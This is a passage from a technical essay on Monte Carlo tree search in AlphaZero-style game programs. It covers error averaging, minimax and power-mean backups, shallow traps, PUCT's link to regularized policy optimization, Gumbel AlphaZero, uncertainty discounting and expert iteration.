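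The chain is also easier to escape than the bounds suggest. Orseau and Munos note that their results don't apply to a search that visits each finished position only once. Such a search would exhaust the 20 ways of stopping and reach the best reward within a few dozen simulations. The difficulty also depends on equal priors, since a policy network that strongly favoured continuing could lead the search down the chain early. Finally, the chain has one player and one best ending, whereas a winning strategy in chess or Go must work against every reply and so leads to many winning endings.

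To look for search failures in two-player games, Nguyen and Ramanujan generated artificial games in which every position is a win for one side. They varied the critical rate, which is the chance that a move other than the one guaranteed to preserve the win loses it. The games lasted 50 moves, so the search seldom reached the end of one. To imitate realistic errors, they drew the scores of unfinished positions from Stockfish's evaluations of won and lost chess positions. They ran UCT on 500 games for each combination of settings, with between 10 and 100,000 simulations.

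When the critical rate was 1, so that only one move kept the win, more search led to worse choices whatever the other settings. At 0.9 this happened mainly when there were many moves to choose from and the search explored widely, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. In chess, 40–50% of the positions the researchers sampled had a critical rate above 0.9. They also proved that UCT can get worse with more search even if every position's score is correct, because a search that spreads its visits too widely averages good and bad continuations together until the root moves look alike. The proof requires a huge exploration constant, about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 simulations, but the experiments showed the effect at much lower values.

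These results show that exact rules don't guarantee improvement with every extra simulation. They are weaker evidence about AlphaZero, because its policy network concentrates the search on a few moves and because the errors in the artificial games were random, unrelated to any pattern on the board. Real programs have mostly gained from longer searches, as KataGo's ratings show.

Convergence can't explain those gains either. KataGo became superhuman at a little over 128 simulations per move, too few to try each of the 361 possible first moves on a Go board once, let alone follow them to the end of the game. At that budget, the improvement has to come mainly from the value network's scores for positions a few moves ahead, so it depends on how the errors in those scores combine.

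## What averaging many evaluations cancels and what it leaves

When a search stops long before the end of the game, a move's search value is an average of the network's scores for many positions. Silver and colleagues argued that this averaging is one reason AlphaZero can use a neural network that scores some positions badly, since the errors "tend to cancel out" over a large subtree (all the stored positions below a move). They didn't test this claim separately, and the errors cancel only if they differ from one position to the next.

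### The variance of an average

Suppose a search averages n leaf scores below a move, and the error in each has a standard deviation of s. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two leaves, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of n variances of s² and n(n - 1) covariances of rs², divided by n²:

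$$\frac{n s^2 + n(n-1)\,r s^2}{n^2} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

Averaging more scores shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged, so the variance never falls below s²r. At a correlation of 0.5, 25 scores are slightly less informative than two independent ones, and adding more scores never makes them more informative than those two.

In the earlier example with one good move and fifty bad ones, the program scored each move once and chose a bad one 68% of the time. If it instead averages 25 leaf scores for each bad move, and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average error falls from 0.25 to 0.05. A bad move then needs an error of ten standard deviations to beat the good move's 0.5. The table shows the results when the errors below each move are correlated with one another but not with those below other moves.

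| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the average | Bad move chosen, 25 scores each | Bad move chosen, unlimited scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | less than once in 10<sup>21</sup> | never |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 13% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 48% | 47% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 68% | 68% |

At a correlation of 0.5, averaging the first 25 scores cuts the mistake rate from 68% to 13%, and adding more scores lowers it by at most two more percentage points.

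In real games, errors below different moves are also correlated, and this helps. If q is the correlation between an error below one move and an error below another, the difference between the two averages has a variance of

$$2s^2\left(r - q + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

An error that affects two moves equally does not change the comparison between them. The harmful errors are the ones shared by the leaves below one move but not by the leaves below its rivals.

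### Errors that related positions share

Two leaves below the same move usually share most of the board. If the network misjudges an exchange of pieces, the next few moves will often complete the exchange in some leaves and avoid it in others, so the errors vary. If it misjudges the safety of a large group of stones in a corner while the search is exploring moves elsewhere, the same error can appear in every leaf. Go programs make this kind of shared error when they misjudge groups that form a closed loop.

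AlphaGo Zero's designers tried to make the errors less alike. The rules of Go stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected, so the program put each leaf position into one of eight equivalent orientations at random before scoring it. Silver and colleagues describe this as averaging over different biases. The averaging can remove an error that depends on the orientation, but not one that occurs in all eight. AlphaZero dropped the technique because chess and shogi lack these symmetries.

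*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) compared single value predictions with averages over 15 or 30 steps of lookahead. The averages were much more accurate in Go. The pattern was similar in Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, although the errors levelled off at about 0.2. Averaging made no significant difference in Pong, a table-tennis video game, because the predictions stayed too high or too low by a stable amount. MuZero predicts the positions as well as their values, so these errors don't come only from its value network.

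The variance formula also assumes that the search picks leaves without regard to their scores, but PUCT uses those scores to choose. An overrated position gets more simulations, which lower its average if the new positions they reach don't share the error, as in the earlier rook capture. An underrated position gets fewer simulations, so its low score may go unchecked. Independent errors that survive a search are therefore more likely to make a good move look bad than a bad move look good.

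### Averaging or passing up the best score

The main alternative to averaging is to give each position the value of the best move found from it, as minimax does. Chess programs usually compute this with alpha-beta search, which skips branches that can't affect the result. Silver and colleagues objected that minimax passes the largest errors up to the root.

Minimax and averaging respond very differently to a single new score. Suppose a move has had 100 visits with an average of +0.3, and the search then finds a reply that wins for the opponent. Minimax lowers the move's value to -1 at once. If every later simulation follows the winning reply, the average takes 19 more visits to fall below +0.1 and more than 160 to fall below -0.5. But if the new score is a false +1 at the program's own turn, minimax uses the full +1 as the value, while the average rises by less than 0.01.

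Taking the maximum of noisy scores can easily rank a bad move above a good one. In the fifty-move example, if each bad move received the highest of its 25 independent scores instead of their average, it would have a 44% chance of beating the good move, and at least one of the fifty almost certainly would. Minimax in a two-player game has a milder form of this problem because it takes the lowest score at the opponent's turns.

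In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Coulom (2006) measured both methods in Crazy Stone, his 9×9 Go program. He took 1,500 positions from its self-play games and compared each method's value with a reference value from twice as many simulations. The table gives the root-mean-square error and the average error in points of the final score.

| Simulations | Average: typical error | Average: bias | Maximum: typical error | Maximum: bias |
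|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.44 | -3.32 | 41.70 | +37.00 |
| 2,048 | 4.38 | -3.15 | 6.72 | +5.37 |
| 32,768 | 2.15 | -0.52 | 2.19 | +0.10 |
| 262,144 | 1.85 | -0.58 | 1.49 | +0.25 |

The average was too low because it included the results of inferior moves, while the maximum was too high because the move with the best score was often just the luckiest, which is the optimizer's curse again. The maximum became more accurate than the average only after more than 32,768 simulations. Coulom's program used a mixture that started close to the average and moved towards the maximum as visits increased. The mixture had the smallest errors at almost every search length, though the comparison favours it because he also used it to compute the reference values.

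Crazy Stone scored positions with random playouts, which are very noisy. With a better evaluator, the maximum should become useful sooner. Ramanujan and Selman (2011) found this in Mancala, a board game in which players capture stones, in *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning*. They scored leaves by the difference in captured stones and played two versions of UCT against each other, one that averaged values and one that used minimax. The versions were about equal at 500 positions per move, but the minimax version did better as the search grew. Part of its advantage came from finished games, whose exact results it passed up the tree without averaging them with other values. When the researchers compared only the first 14 moves, where few games end, the minimax version was no better in short searches but still won more often in long ones.

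Later work offers intermediate methods. *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) uses a power mean, which gives a position with n visits the value

$$\left(\sum_i \frac{T_i}{n}\, X_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where T<sub>i</sub> is the number of visits to move i and X<sub>i</sub> is its value, scaled so that it is not negative. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. If one move has 90 visits and a value of 0.4, and another has 10 visits and a value of 0.9, the average is 0.45, the power mean with p = 4 is about 0.55, and the maximum is 0.9. Tran, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT*, proved that for any fixed p, with suitable exploration settings, the expected error at the root shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Their result concerns one decision-maker facing chance events, not two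 opponents.

A learned evaluator probably does not need averaging. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, but averaging may not be the reason, because the programs also differed in their evaluators and in how they chose which positions to search. Since 2020, Stockfish has combined a neural-network evaluator with alpha-beta search, which does not average. *Minimax Strikes Back* (2020) found in experiments that a form of minimax search was better than UCT for training a program without a policy network. Averaging reduces the effect of independent errors, but if the evaluator is accurate enough, responding quickly to refutations can matter more.

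### Greedy backups in training

The same choice arises when a program trains its value network. AlphaZero trains the network to predict the results of games it plays against itself, and those games include deliberately varied moves that it wouldn't play in a match. Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers, in *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*, compared this target with three others taken from the search tree:

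- the average value of the current position
- the average value of the most-visited move
- the network's score for the single leaf reached by following the most-visited move at every step, which they call a greedy backup.

The average value of the current position has the least noise, but it includes the results of every move the search tried, including inferior ones. The greedy backup leaves out the inferior moves but relies on a single noisy score.

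The first test of the four targets used a corridor of eight squares. Moving right all the way earns 0.1, leaving on one side earns 0, and leaving on the other earns -1. Averaging makes moving right look bad. If the search tried all three moves equally on the last square, the square's value would be (0.1 + 0 - 1)/3 = -0.3, which is worse than leaving earlier for 0. After 40,000 training games with 100 simulations per move, only the program with greedy backups had learned to move right from every square. It had visited the seventh square 540 times, compared with 14 for the program with AlphaZero's own target.

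The advantage almost disappeared in real games. In Connect-Four and in Breakthrough, a game of racing pieces across a small board, all three search-based targets beat AlphaZero's target but differed little from each other. Willemsen and colleagues suggest that the extra noise in greedy backups may have mattered more in these games, and they leave open whether the optimizer's curse inflates the backups' value estimates. Averaging can hide a good line of play, as it did in the corridor, but the results from the two board games suggest that this seldom determines how well a program learns.

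### Shallow traps

Averaging is most dangerous when the opponent has one winning reply among many harmless ones. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies to a move, and one wins while the other 29 leave the player at +0.2. After one visit to each reply, the move's average is (29 × 0.2 - 1)/30 = +0.16, although its true value is -1. Another 30 visits to the winning reply would lower the average only to -0.42.

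The dilution is much worse if the opponent needs several accurate moves. If the search spread its visits evenly over 30 moves at each of the opponent's next three turns, only one simulation in 27,000 would follow all three winning moves. PUCT and UCT shift visits towards good replies, but only once the scores show which replies are good.

These short forced losses are the shallow traps mentioned earlier. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, define a trap's level as the depth of the winning line, which a minimax search one step deeper is certain to find. In 200 grandmaster chess games, about 12% of the positions after 47 moves, counting both players', had a shallow trap for the player to move. Such traps are rare in Go, where a game seldom ends abruptly. The researchers suggest that this helps explain why UCT succeeded in Go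 before it did in chess.

They then ran UCT on chess positions with traps, giving it as much search as minimax needed to find the traps. In a position with a level-1 trap, UCT valued the losing move at -0.250 and its preferred move at -0.083. With a level-5 trap, the values were -0.066 and -0.056, too close to separate a certain loss from a reasonable move. Starting the search inside the trap helped only at level 3, where UCT's estimate quickly approached -1. At levels 5 and 7, the estimate usually stayed above -0.15, even with ten times as much search as minimax. About 70% of UCT's simulations searched beyond the depth of the level-5 trap, and nearly 95% searched beyond that of the level-7 trap.

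The survey *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) also identifies averaging as the basic drawback of plain tree search in games with many traps. One remedy is to add shallow minimax searches, which catch short forced losses without needing an evaluator.

AlphaZero has a different remedy. If its policy network gives the winning reply a high probability, the search can send most of its visits there immediately. But *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) warns that the network can have blind spots for critical moves.

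### When more search leads to worse moves

In the artificial games that Nguyen and Ramanujan generated, a longer search could choose worse moves, whereas a search that misses a trap only fails to improve. The structure of these critical win-loss games explains why. If the player to move is losing, every move loses. If the player is winning, one move is certain to keep the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, the critical rate.

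With b legal moves, the share of moves that keep a win is on average

$$k = 1 - \gamma + \frac{\gamma}{b}$$

Let f be the share of positions, at a given depth below a first move, that are wins for the player who made that move. When that player moves, the share becomes kf. When the opponent moves, it becomes 1 - k(1 - f). Both steps multiply the difference in f between a good first move and a losing one by k, so after m further moves the difference is only k<sup>m</sup>. With a critical rate of 1 and ten legal moves, k is 0.1.

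| Moves after the first | Wins below the good move | Wins below the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% |
| 3 | 91% | 90.9% |
| 4 | 9.1% | 9.09% |

When a search tries all moves equally, a small one takes many of its scores from the top rows, where the two moves are easy to tell apart, while a larger one takes most of its scores from deeper rows, where the two moves are almost identical. The larger search therefore chooses worse even if every score is correct. At a critical rate of 0.5 and ten legal moves, k is 0.55, and a difference of about nine percentage points remains after four moves.

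Theorem 1 in the study gives a condition that forces UCT to search in this even way. For each move, UCT adds a bonus of c√(ln n/n<sub>a</sub>) to the average score, where n is the number of visits to the position and n<sub>a</sub> the number to the move. Scores in the study lie between 0 and 1, so no move can lead another by more than 1. If c is large enough, even the smallest difference in bonus outweighs that lead, and the search always picks the less-visited move. For a critical rate of 1 and a search of N positions, this happens when

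$$c \ge \sqrt{\frac{N^3}{2 \ln N}}$$

This formula gives the constant of about 8,500 mentioned earlier for a search of 1,000 simulations.

Nguyen and Ramanujan divided UCT's accuracy after a longer search by its accuracy after ten simulations, so a ratio below 1 meant that more search had lowered accuracy. At a critical rate of 1, longer search also lowered accuracy in games of 200 and 2,000 moves and with scores modelled on Othello instead of chess. When they gave UCT the true value of every position, longer search lowered accuracy only with heavy exploration, so at ordinary settings the loss depended on errors in the scores.

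Replacing averages with minimax values did not solve the problem. Alpha-beta search also got worse with depth, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 or more. In these games a position's value is a poor guide to its neighbours' values, and the study, like earlier work, identifies this as a main cause.

To find out whether real chess has high critical rates, Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled positions 10 and 36 moves into games of random play and of strong play. They had Stockfish search each position to a depth of 20 moves and each position reachable from it in one move to a depth of 19, and counted how often a move changed which side Stockfish favoured. This produced the earlier figure of 40–50% of positions with a critical rate above 0.9. Because the measure ignores draws, a move that turns a tiny advantage into a tiny disadvantage counts as turning a win into a loss, so the true rate may be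 considerably lower in level positions.

AlphaZero's search also spreads its visits much less evenly than the search in the theorem. Schrittwieser and colleagues scale MuZero's search values to between 0 and 1, as in the study, and use an exploration constant of about 1.25. UCT and PUCT calculate their exploration bonuses differently, so their constants aren't directly comparable, but their visit counts are. With 30 legal moves and 800 simulations, an even search gives each move about 27 visits. Under PUCT with equal priors, a move worth 0.2 less than the best gets about five visits, and the same move with a prior of 0.01 gets about one.

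AlphaZero's success probably owes more to its learned prior than to less exploration. Less exploration can't explain all of it, since UCT also got worse at ordinary settings when the critical rate was 1. UCT must try every move from a position before repeating any, whereas AlphaZero can keep following the few moves its policy network rates highest. If those moves usually preserve a win, the averages below good and bad first moves stay far apart. Nguyen and Ramanujan did not test a search with a learned prior, and they left open whether the effect occurs in real games.

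## Why the most-visited move is played, and what the policy prior does

Averaging leaves some moves with a Q that is too high. The third premise is that a single high score does not decide which move the program plays. AlphaZero-style programs limit the effect of such a score by playing the most-visited move instead of the one with the highest Q, and by using the policy network's priors to influence which moves get visited.

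### A high score has to last

AlphaGo, the first program in this family, already played the most-visited move, as Silver, Huang and colleagues reported in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016).

Suppose a chess program has used 790 of its 800 simulations, and its main move has 700 visits and a Q of +0.20. The next simulation tries a sacrifice for the first time, and the value network scores the resulting position at +0.60. If the search stopped there, a program that chose the move with the highest Q would play the sacrifice based on a single score. If the search continues and the next simulation finds a refutation scored at -0.50, the sacrifice's Q drops to +0.05 and PUCT selects the main move again. A program that plays the most-visited move plays the main move in both cases.

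The two rules usually agree, because PUCT keeps sending simulations to a move with a high Q until it has many visits or its Q has fallen. When they disagree, the search has often run out of time while checking a promising move. Choosing by Q would then mean comparing an average of a few scores with a much less noisy average of hundreds. The same unequal noise made the program in the fifty-move example go wrong so often.

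If the sacrifice really is worth +0.60, the rule will also make the program miss it, because the sacrifice needs about 700 visits to overtake the main move. And if the value network overrates every position that the sacrifice leads to, its Q will stay high and it will keep gaining visits, at a rate that depends partly on the prior.

### Visit shares as a compromise

The main result of *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* is that the share of visits each move receives approximates the solution to an optimization problem. The objective favors giving larger shares to moves with a high Q, but penalizes departures from the prior.

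The first step is to rewrite PUCT in terms of visit shares. Let A be the number of legal moves, N the number of simulations so far, and n<sub>a</sub> the number that went through move a. To avoid dividing by zero, the paper counts one extra visit for each move, so the visit share is

$$\hat\pi_a = \frac{1+n_a}{A+N}$$

The PUCT total for a move with prior P<sub>a</sub> and search value q<sub>a</sub> then becomes

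$$q_a + \lambda\,\frac{P_a}{\hat\pi_a}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{c\,\sqrt{N}}{A+N}$$

The bonus therefore depends on the ratio of a move's prior to its visit share. A move whose visit share is twice its prior gets a bonus of λ/2, and one whose share is half its prior gets 2λ.

The second step is to find the set of shares y that maximizes

$$\sum_a q_a\,y_a \;-\; \lambda \sum_a P_a \log\frac{P_a}{y_a}$$

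The first sum is the average Q of a program that plays each move with probability y<sub>a</sub>. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when the shares equal the priors, and it grows without limit as the share of any move with a positive prior approaches zero. The best solution therefore gives every such move a positive share.

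Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give a short derivation of the solution. If a move's share rises slightly, the objective changes at a rate of q<sub>a</sub> + λP<sub>a</sub>/y<sub>a</sub>, which is the move's PUCT total. If two moves had different totals, shifting some share from the lower to the higher would improve the result. At the maximum, all the totals must therefore equal some common value α, which gives

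$$y_a = \frac{\lambda\,P_a}{\alpha - q_a}$$

Here α has to be larger than every q<sub>a</sub>, and only one such value makes the shares add up to 1. A computer can find it in a few steps.

PUCT always picks the move with the highest total, which is the move whose extra visit would raise the objective fastest. The paper also proves that this move never has more than its target share under this solution, so each simulation goes to a move at or below its target. If the targets stayed constant, no visit share would differ from its target by more than (A - 1)/(A + N). With three moves and 100 simulations, that limit is two percentage points. With the 362 moves of Go and 800 simulations, it is 31 points, so the guarantee is weak in Go. In a real search, the targets also change because q<sub>a</sub> changes as the tree grows.

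The penalty weight λ falls roughly as c/√N, so making a search a hundred times longer reduces λ to about a tenth. When α is close to the best move's Q, the same formula gives the earlier estimate of about cP√N/Δ visits for a move worth Δ less than the best.

### Three moves, one of them overrated

In this example, a program has three legal moves. A has a prior of 0.60 and a Q of 0.10, B has a prior of 0.38 and a Q of 0.12, and C has a prior of 0.02 and a Q of 0.30. C's true value is 0, but the value network overestimates every position it leads to, so its Q stays at 0.30 however often the search visits it. The constant c is 1.5. The table gives the visit shares from the formula, and the last column shows what C's share would be if the search had corrected its Q to 0.

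| Simulations | Penalty weight λ | A | B | C, uncorrected | C, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.146 | 42% | 29% | 29% | 1.2% |
| 800 | 0.053 | 16% | 11% | 73% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 4% | 3% | 92% | 0.2% |

At 100 simulations the program still plays A. C becomes the most-visited move after about 130, and it has nearly three quarters of the visits at 800, the number MuZero uses for each move in board games. The policy prior gave C one-thirtieth the probability of A, but this delayed the mistake by only about a hundred simulations. More search increases the wrong move's share of the visits, because the penalty from its low prior shrinks while the error in Q does not.

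C's prior has almost no effect on the later rows. Once α is close to 0.30, A gets about 1.5 × 0.60 × √N/0.20 visits and B gets about 1.5 × 0.38 × √N/0.18, for a total of about 7.7√N, and C gets the rest.

A low prior has a stronger effect before a move's first visit. The table assumes that C's Q is 0.30 from the start, but AlphaGo Zero gives unvisited moves a Q of 0, so it would first try C after a little over 80 simulations. It would then send almost every simulation there until C caught up. With a prior of 0.001 instead of 0.02, the first visit would come after about 7,500 simulations, far more than the 1,600 AlphaGo Zero used per move in training. A very low prior can therefore keep an overrated move out of a search, but it can also keep out an excellent move that the policy network failed to recognise.

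The penalty also delays small corrections. With C's Q corrected to 0, B is the best move, but A has the higher prior and keeps the most visits until about 1,100 simulations. A gap in Q has the same effect in the formula whether it comes from an error or from a real difference between the moves. Only a lower Q for C stops the program from eventually playing it, so the outcome depends on the earlier premises: whether the search reaches positions that the network judges more accurately, and whether the errors below C cancel.

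### Acting on the formula instead of the visits

If the visits only approximate the formula, a program could use the formula directly. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* gives three reasons for doing so. Visit counts change slowly after the search finds a good move. They are also too coarse after a short search, since with five simulations each move's share of the visits must be a multiple of one fifth. Finally, training on visit counts teaches the policy network nothing useful about moves that the search never tried.

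The paper tested the idea on a scaled-down MuZero, using the formula to choose moves, to guide simulations inside the tree and to train the policy network. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, the modified program did much better than the original with 5 simulations per move. From about 24 simulations the two performed similarly, although the modified one kept a small lead at 50. The gain at 5 simulations came mainly from using the formula to train the policy network, while the gain at 50 came mainly from using it to guide simulations inside the tree.

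Frankston and Howard went further with RMCTS, a search that doesn't adapt the visits at all. It divides the simulations among the moves in advance, in proportion to the priors, then applies the formula at every position from the leaves back to the root. In one of their examples, a player can go left for a reward of 1, or go right and then choose between -3 and 2. The two choices on the right have equal priors, so averaging by the priors would value going right at -0.5, less than the 1 for going left. With 1,003 simulations, the formula puts less than half a percent of the weight on the -3, values going right at 1.98, and gives that move a probability of 98.4%.

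Dividing the simulations in advance wastes some of them on poor moves, but it lets the computer evaluate many positions at once. From a single Othello position, RMCTS ran 2,048 simulations in 14 milliseconds, while the usual method took 790 milliseconds. In Othello, Connect-4 and Dots-and-Boxes, RMCTS took about a third as long as the usual method to train networks of similar quality.

In both programs, a false high score can affect the choice of move before it has attracted more visits. Neither program played worse overall as a result. This is some evidence that a program can avoid exploitation without relying on the slowness of visit counts, as long as it keeps the penalty for leaving the prior. But the tests were on video games, simulated robots and small board games, and neither study measured exploitation separately.

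### Removing AlphaGo's policy network

Silver and colleagues held a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with different components removed. Two versions differed from the full program only in how they scored leaves, one using only the value network and the other only rollouts. The full program, which gave the two scores equal weight, won at least 95% of its games against the other versions. They concluded that the two methods complement each other, because the value network approximates the results of games between strong players, while a rollout gives the exact result of a game between weak ones. Their mistakes therefore differ and partly cancel when the program averages the scores.

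Removing the policy network also made AlphaGo much weaker, even when it kept the value network and could still estimate the result after every move. The weaker versions still had priors, but these came from a much simpler function based on small patterns of stones and a few other features.

Participants in an online discussion of this result offered several explanations:

- The policy network saves computation. It rates all the moves in a position at once, whereas the value network would have to score up to 361 new positions to do the same.
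- A second network adds robustness because its errors differ from the value network's. If so, a second value network might help as much.
- The prior keeps the search away from the value network's mistakes, such as moves that only disguise a lost position.
- The best move to examine isn't always the move with the highest estimated value. A type of move that usually fails but sometimes wins outright deserves a closer look.

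The participants also disagreed about how much computation could replace the policy network. One guessed that a search without it would do better if it had about 40 times as much computation. Another doubted this, and pointed to a position where the policy network had given the eventual best move a prior of 35%, more than 120 times the 1/361 it would have had under equal priors. This participant later noted that the comparison exaggerates the benefit, because AlphaGo's simpler pattern function was already better than equal priors.

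Silver and colleagues also found that the policy network that plays better by itself can be the worse prior for search, which supports the last explanation in the list. They compared a network trained on human games with a stronger one trained further by playing against itself. The stronger network won more than 80% of games between the two without search, but the network trained on human games worked better inside the search. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas the self-trained network concentrates on the single move it rates best. The result was the opposite for the value network, which gave better play when trained on games by the stronger network.

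AlphaGo Zero and its successors build this into training. Their policy networks are trained to predict how many visits each move will get, so they learn which moves a search will concentrate on. Such training can't explain the AlphaGo result, since AlphaGo's policy network learned only to predict the next move in human games.

The tournament doesn't settle whether the prior mainly saves computation or mainly keeps the search away from errors. A test could give the version without a policy network steadily more simulations. The gap should close if the prior mainly saves computation, but remain or even widen if it mainly prevents exploitation, because the extra simulations would find more overrated moves. The three-move example suggests that the protection against exploitation would be limited in long searches, since a prior of 2% delayed the overrated move only briefly.

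### Gumbel AlphaZero

A prior can also make a search worse than no search. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka et al., 2022) gives an example with three moves that have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true values of 0, 0 and 1. A program that picks moves at random according to the priors gets 0.2 on average. A program that spends two simulations on the two moves with the highest priors, then plays the better of them, always gets 0 because it never tries the third move, even though the scores it uses are exact.

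AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root during training, so that the search sometimes tries unlikely moves. Danihelka and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee an improvement, and can even spoil a policy that was already perfect. Their alternative, Gumbel AlphaZero, works in three steps at the root:

1. For each move, draw a random number g<sub>a</sub> from the Gumbel distribution and add it to the logarithm of the prior.
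2. Simulate only the moves with the highest sums.
3. Among these, play the move with the highest value of g<sub>a</sub> + log P<sub>a</sub> + σ(q<sub>a</sub>), where σ is any function that increases with Q.

Because g<sub>a</sub> is drawn from a Gumbel distribution, the move with the highest g<sub>a</sub> + log P<sub>a</sub> is a random draw from the priors, exactly as if the program had played without search. This move is always among those simulated. Adding σ(q<sub>a</sub>) can replace it only with a move that has a higher Q, so if the Q values are correct, the final choice is at least as good as this draw for every set of random numbers. In the example, two simulations now include the winning move 49% of the time. With enough weight on Q, the program's average result is therefore 0.49, compared with 0.2 for the prior and 0 for the earlier method.

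The program divides its simulations among the candidates using Sequential Halving. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, it visits each candidate about 3 times and drops the worse half, then visits the remaining 8 about 6 more times each, the next 4 about 12 more times and the last 2 about 25 more times. The two finalists get roughly 46 visits each. Moves compared at any stage have had the same number of visits, so the program avoids comparing an average of a few lucky scores with an average of many scores.

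MuZero failed to learn 9×9 Go when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, but the Gumbel version learned reliably with only 2. With 400 simulations, the Gumbel version played at least as well as MuZero in full-size Go and about as well in chess. The Gumbel changes therefore matter most when there are few simulations compared with the number of moves, since visit counts and PUCT already work well when there are many.

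The guarantee assumes correct Q values, which a value network does not supply. Danihelka and colleagues set

$$\sigma(q_a) = \left(50 + \max_b N_b\right) q_a$$

for board games, where the second term in the brackets is the visit count of the most-visited move. With 50 visits the multiplier is 100. A lead of 0.1 in Q then adds 10 to a move's total, while a prior thirty times as large adds only log 30, or 3.4. Once an overrated move is among the candidates, its prior gives little protection.

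Too much weight on Q can do harm. Danihelka and colleagues tested this on the video game Beam Rider, in which the program can't see the whole state of the game. They varied the multiplier over a range of 10,000 to 1, and the program did worse with large values, which made it almost ignore the prior. The same concern applies when a program searches with a learned model of the game, since faults in the model also end up in Q.

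### Discounting uncertain scores

Gumbel AlphaZero applies the same multiplier to every move, even if one has been visited fifty times and another once. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, replace it with a separate multiplier for each move, which depends on how uncertain the move's score is. They define a move's advantage A<sub>a</sub> as its Q minus the average Q of all moves weighted by their priors. The new probability of the move is proportional to

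$$P_a \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_a^2}\,A_a\right)$$

Here β sets the penalty for leaving the prior, σ<sub>a</sub> is the standard deviation of the error in the advantage, and τ is the typical size of true advantages. Smith and Winkler use the same fraction to correct for the optimizer's curse. It keeps a move with a noisy score close to its prior, whether the score is high or low.

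The derivation assumes that the errors are normally distributed, independent between moves and zero on average. Oren and colleagues estimate the size of the errors by assuming that the variance of the error in a move's Q is inversely proportional to the move's visit count.

Suppose the three moves in the earlier example have the same priors and Q values, but A has 60 visits, B has 38 and C has one. If each error's variance is 1 divided by the move's visit count, and β is 0.01 and τ² is 0.08, as in the board-game experiments, C gets a probability of 8% and B gets 72%. Without the discount, C would get almost 100%.

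Oren and colleagues tested the method by training each version five times in 9×9 Go, with 64 simulations per move. The version with the discount was on average 108 Elo points stronger than Gumbel AlphaZero, enough to win about 65% of games. They also gave the network an extra output that predicts the Q of every move, including those the search hasn't visited. This weakened the ordinary Gumbel program but raised the discounted version's lead to 277 points, or about 83% of games. These predictions contain more information about individual moves but also more noise, which suggests that a program must discount the noise before it can use them.

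A second experiment removed the effect of training by giving every version the same network. The versions played 9×9 Go and chess with budgets of 8, 24, 64, 128 and 256 simulations. The version with both the discount and the extra output was the strongest at every budget in both games. The discount alone helped or made no difference at most budgets, but not at 8 and 24. Ordinary PUCT was the weakest in nearly every comparison, although the shared network came from Gumbel training, which may have put PUCT at a disadvantage. The researchers had also tuned β and τ² on 9×9 Go at 64 simulations while leaving the older methods' settings unchanged. The chess results are more convincing in this respect because they used the settings from Go.

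To check their assumptions about errors, Oren and colleagues took 8,192 opening positions in 9×9 Go and compared the network's prediction for each move with its evaluation of the position one move later. The differences varied more for predictions about individual moves than for those about whole positions, and they varied most for moves that had received little search in training. They were roughly normally distributed, but with heavier tails.

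This measurement can't detect the most harmful errors. It compares the network with itself, so if the network misjudges a group of stones both before and after a move, the difference between the two evaluations is close to zero. The assumption that errors average zero is also doubtful in a real search. When Oren and colleagues train the extra output, they account for the possibility that a move has many visits partly because its first scores were too high. They call this a winner's curse and note that this bias doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of visits.

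They tested the effect of such bias in 20 small mazes whose true values they could calculate. When the errors were random and of known size, the new method beat every alternative, and its lead grew with the noise. When the evaluations were also biased, it still did best, but its lead was smaller and no longer grew with the noise.

The discount therefore helps against scores that are high by luck, but not against an error shared by every position the search can reach below a move. If C's Q stays at 0.30 for 100 visits, the formula treats it as reliable and again gives C a probability of almost 100%. No rule for weighing visits, priors and Q can reveal a shared error, so the network has to change.

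## How training on search results repairs the networks

The fourth premise is that training repairs the errors that search exploits. AlphaZero's networks stay fixed while the program chooses a move, but they change between games. They are trained on games in which search chose the moves, so if search keeps leading to positions that the networks overrate, those positions and the results of the games end up in the training data.

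### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named this kind of training expert iteration. The expert is the search, which is slow but plays well. The apprentice is a network that learns to imitate the expert's choices. A better apprentice then guides the next search, which gives the apprentice something better to imitate. Silver and colleagues developed the same method independently for AlphaGo Zero. In an AlphaZero-style program the loop runs as follows:

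1. Search from the current position and record each move's share of the visits.
2. Play a move, and repeat until the game ends.
3. Label every position in the game with the final result z, which is +1, 0 or -1 for the player to move.
4. Adjust the network so that its priors move towards the visit shares and its scores towards the results.
5. Play new games with the adjusted network.

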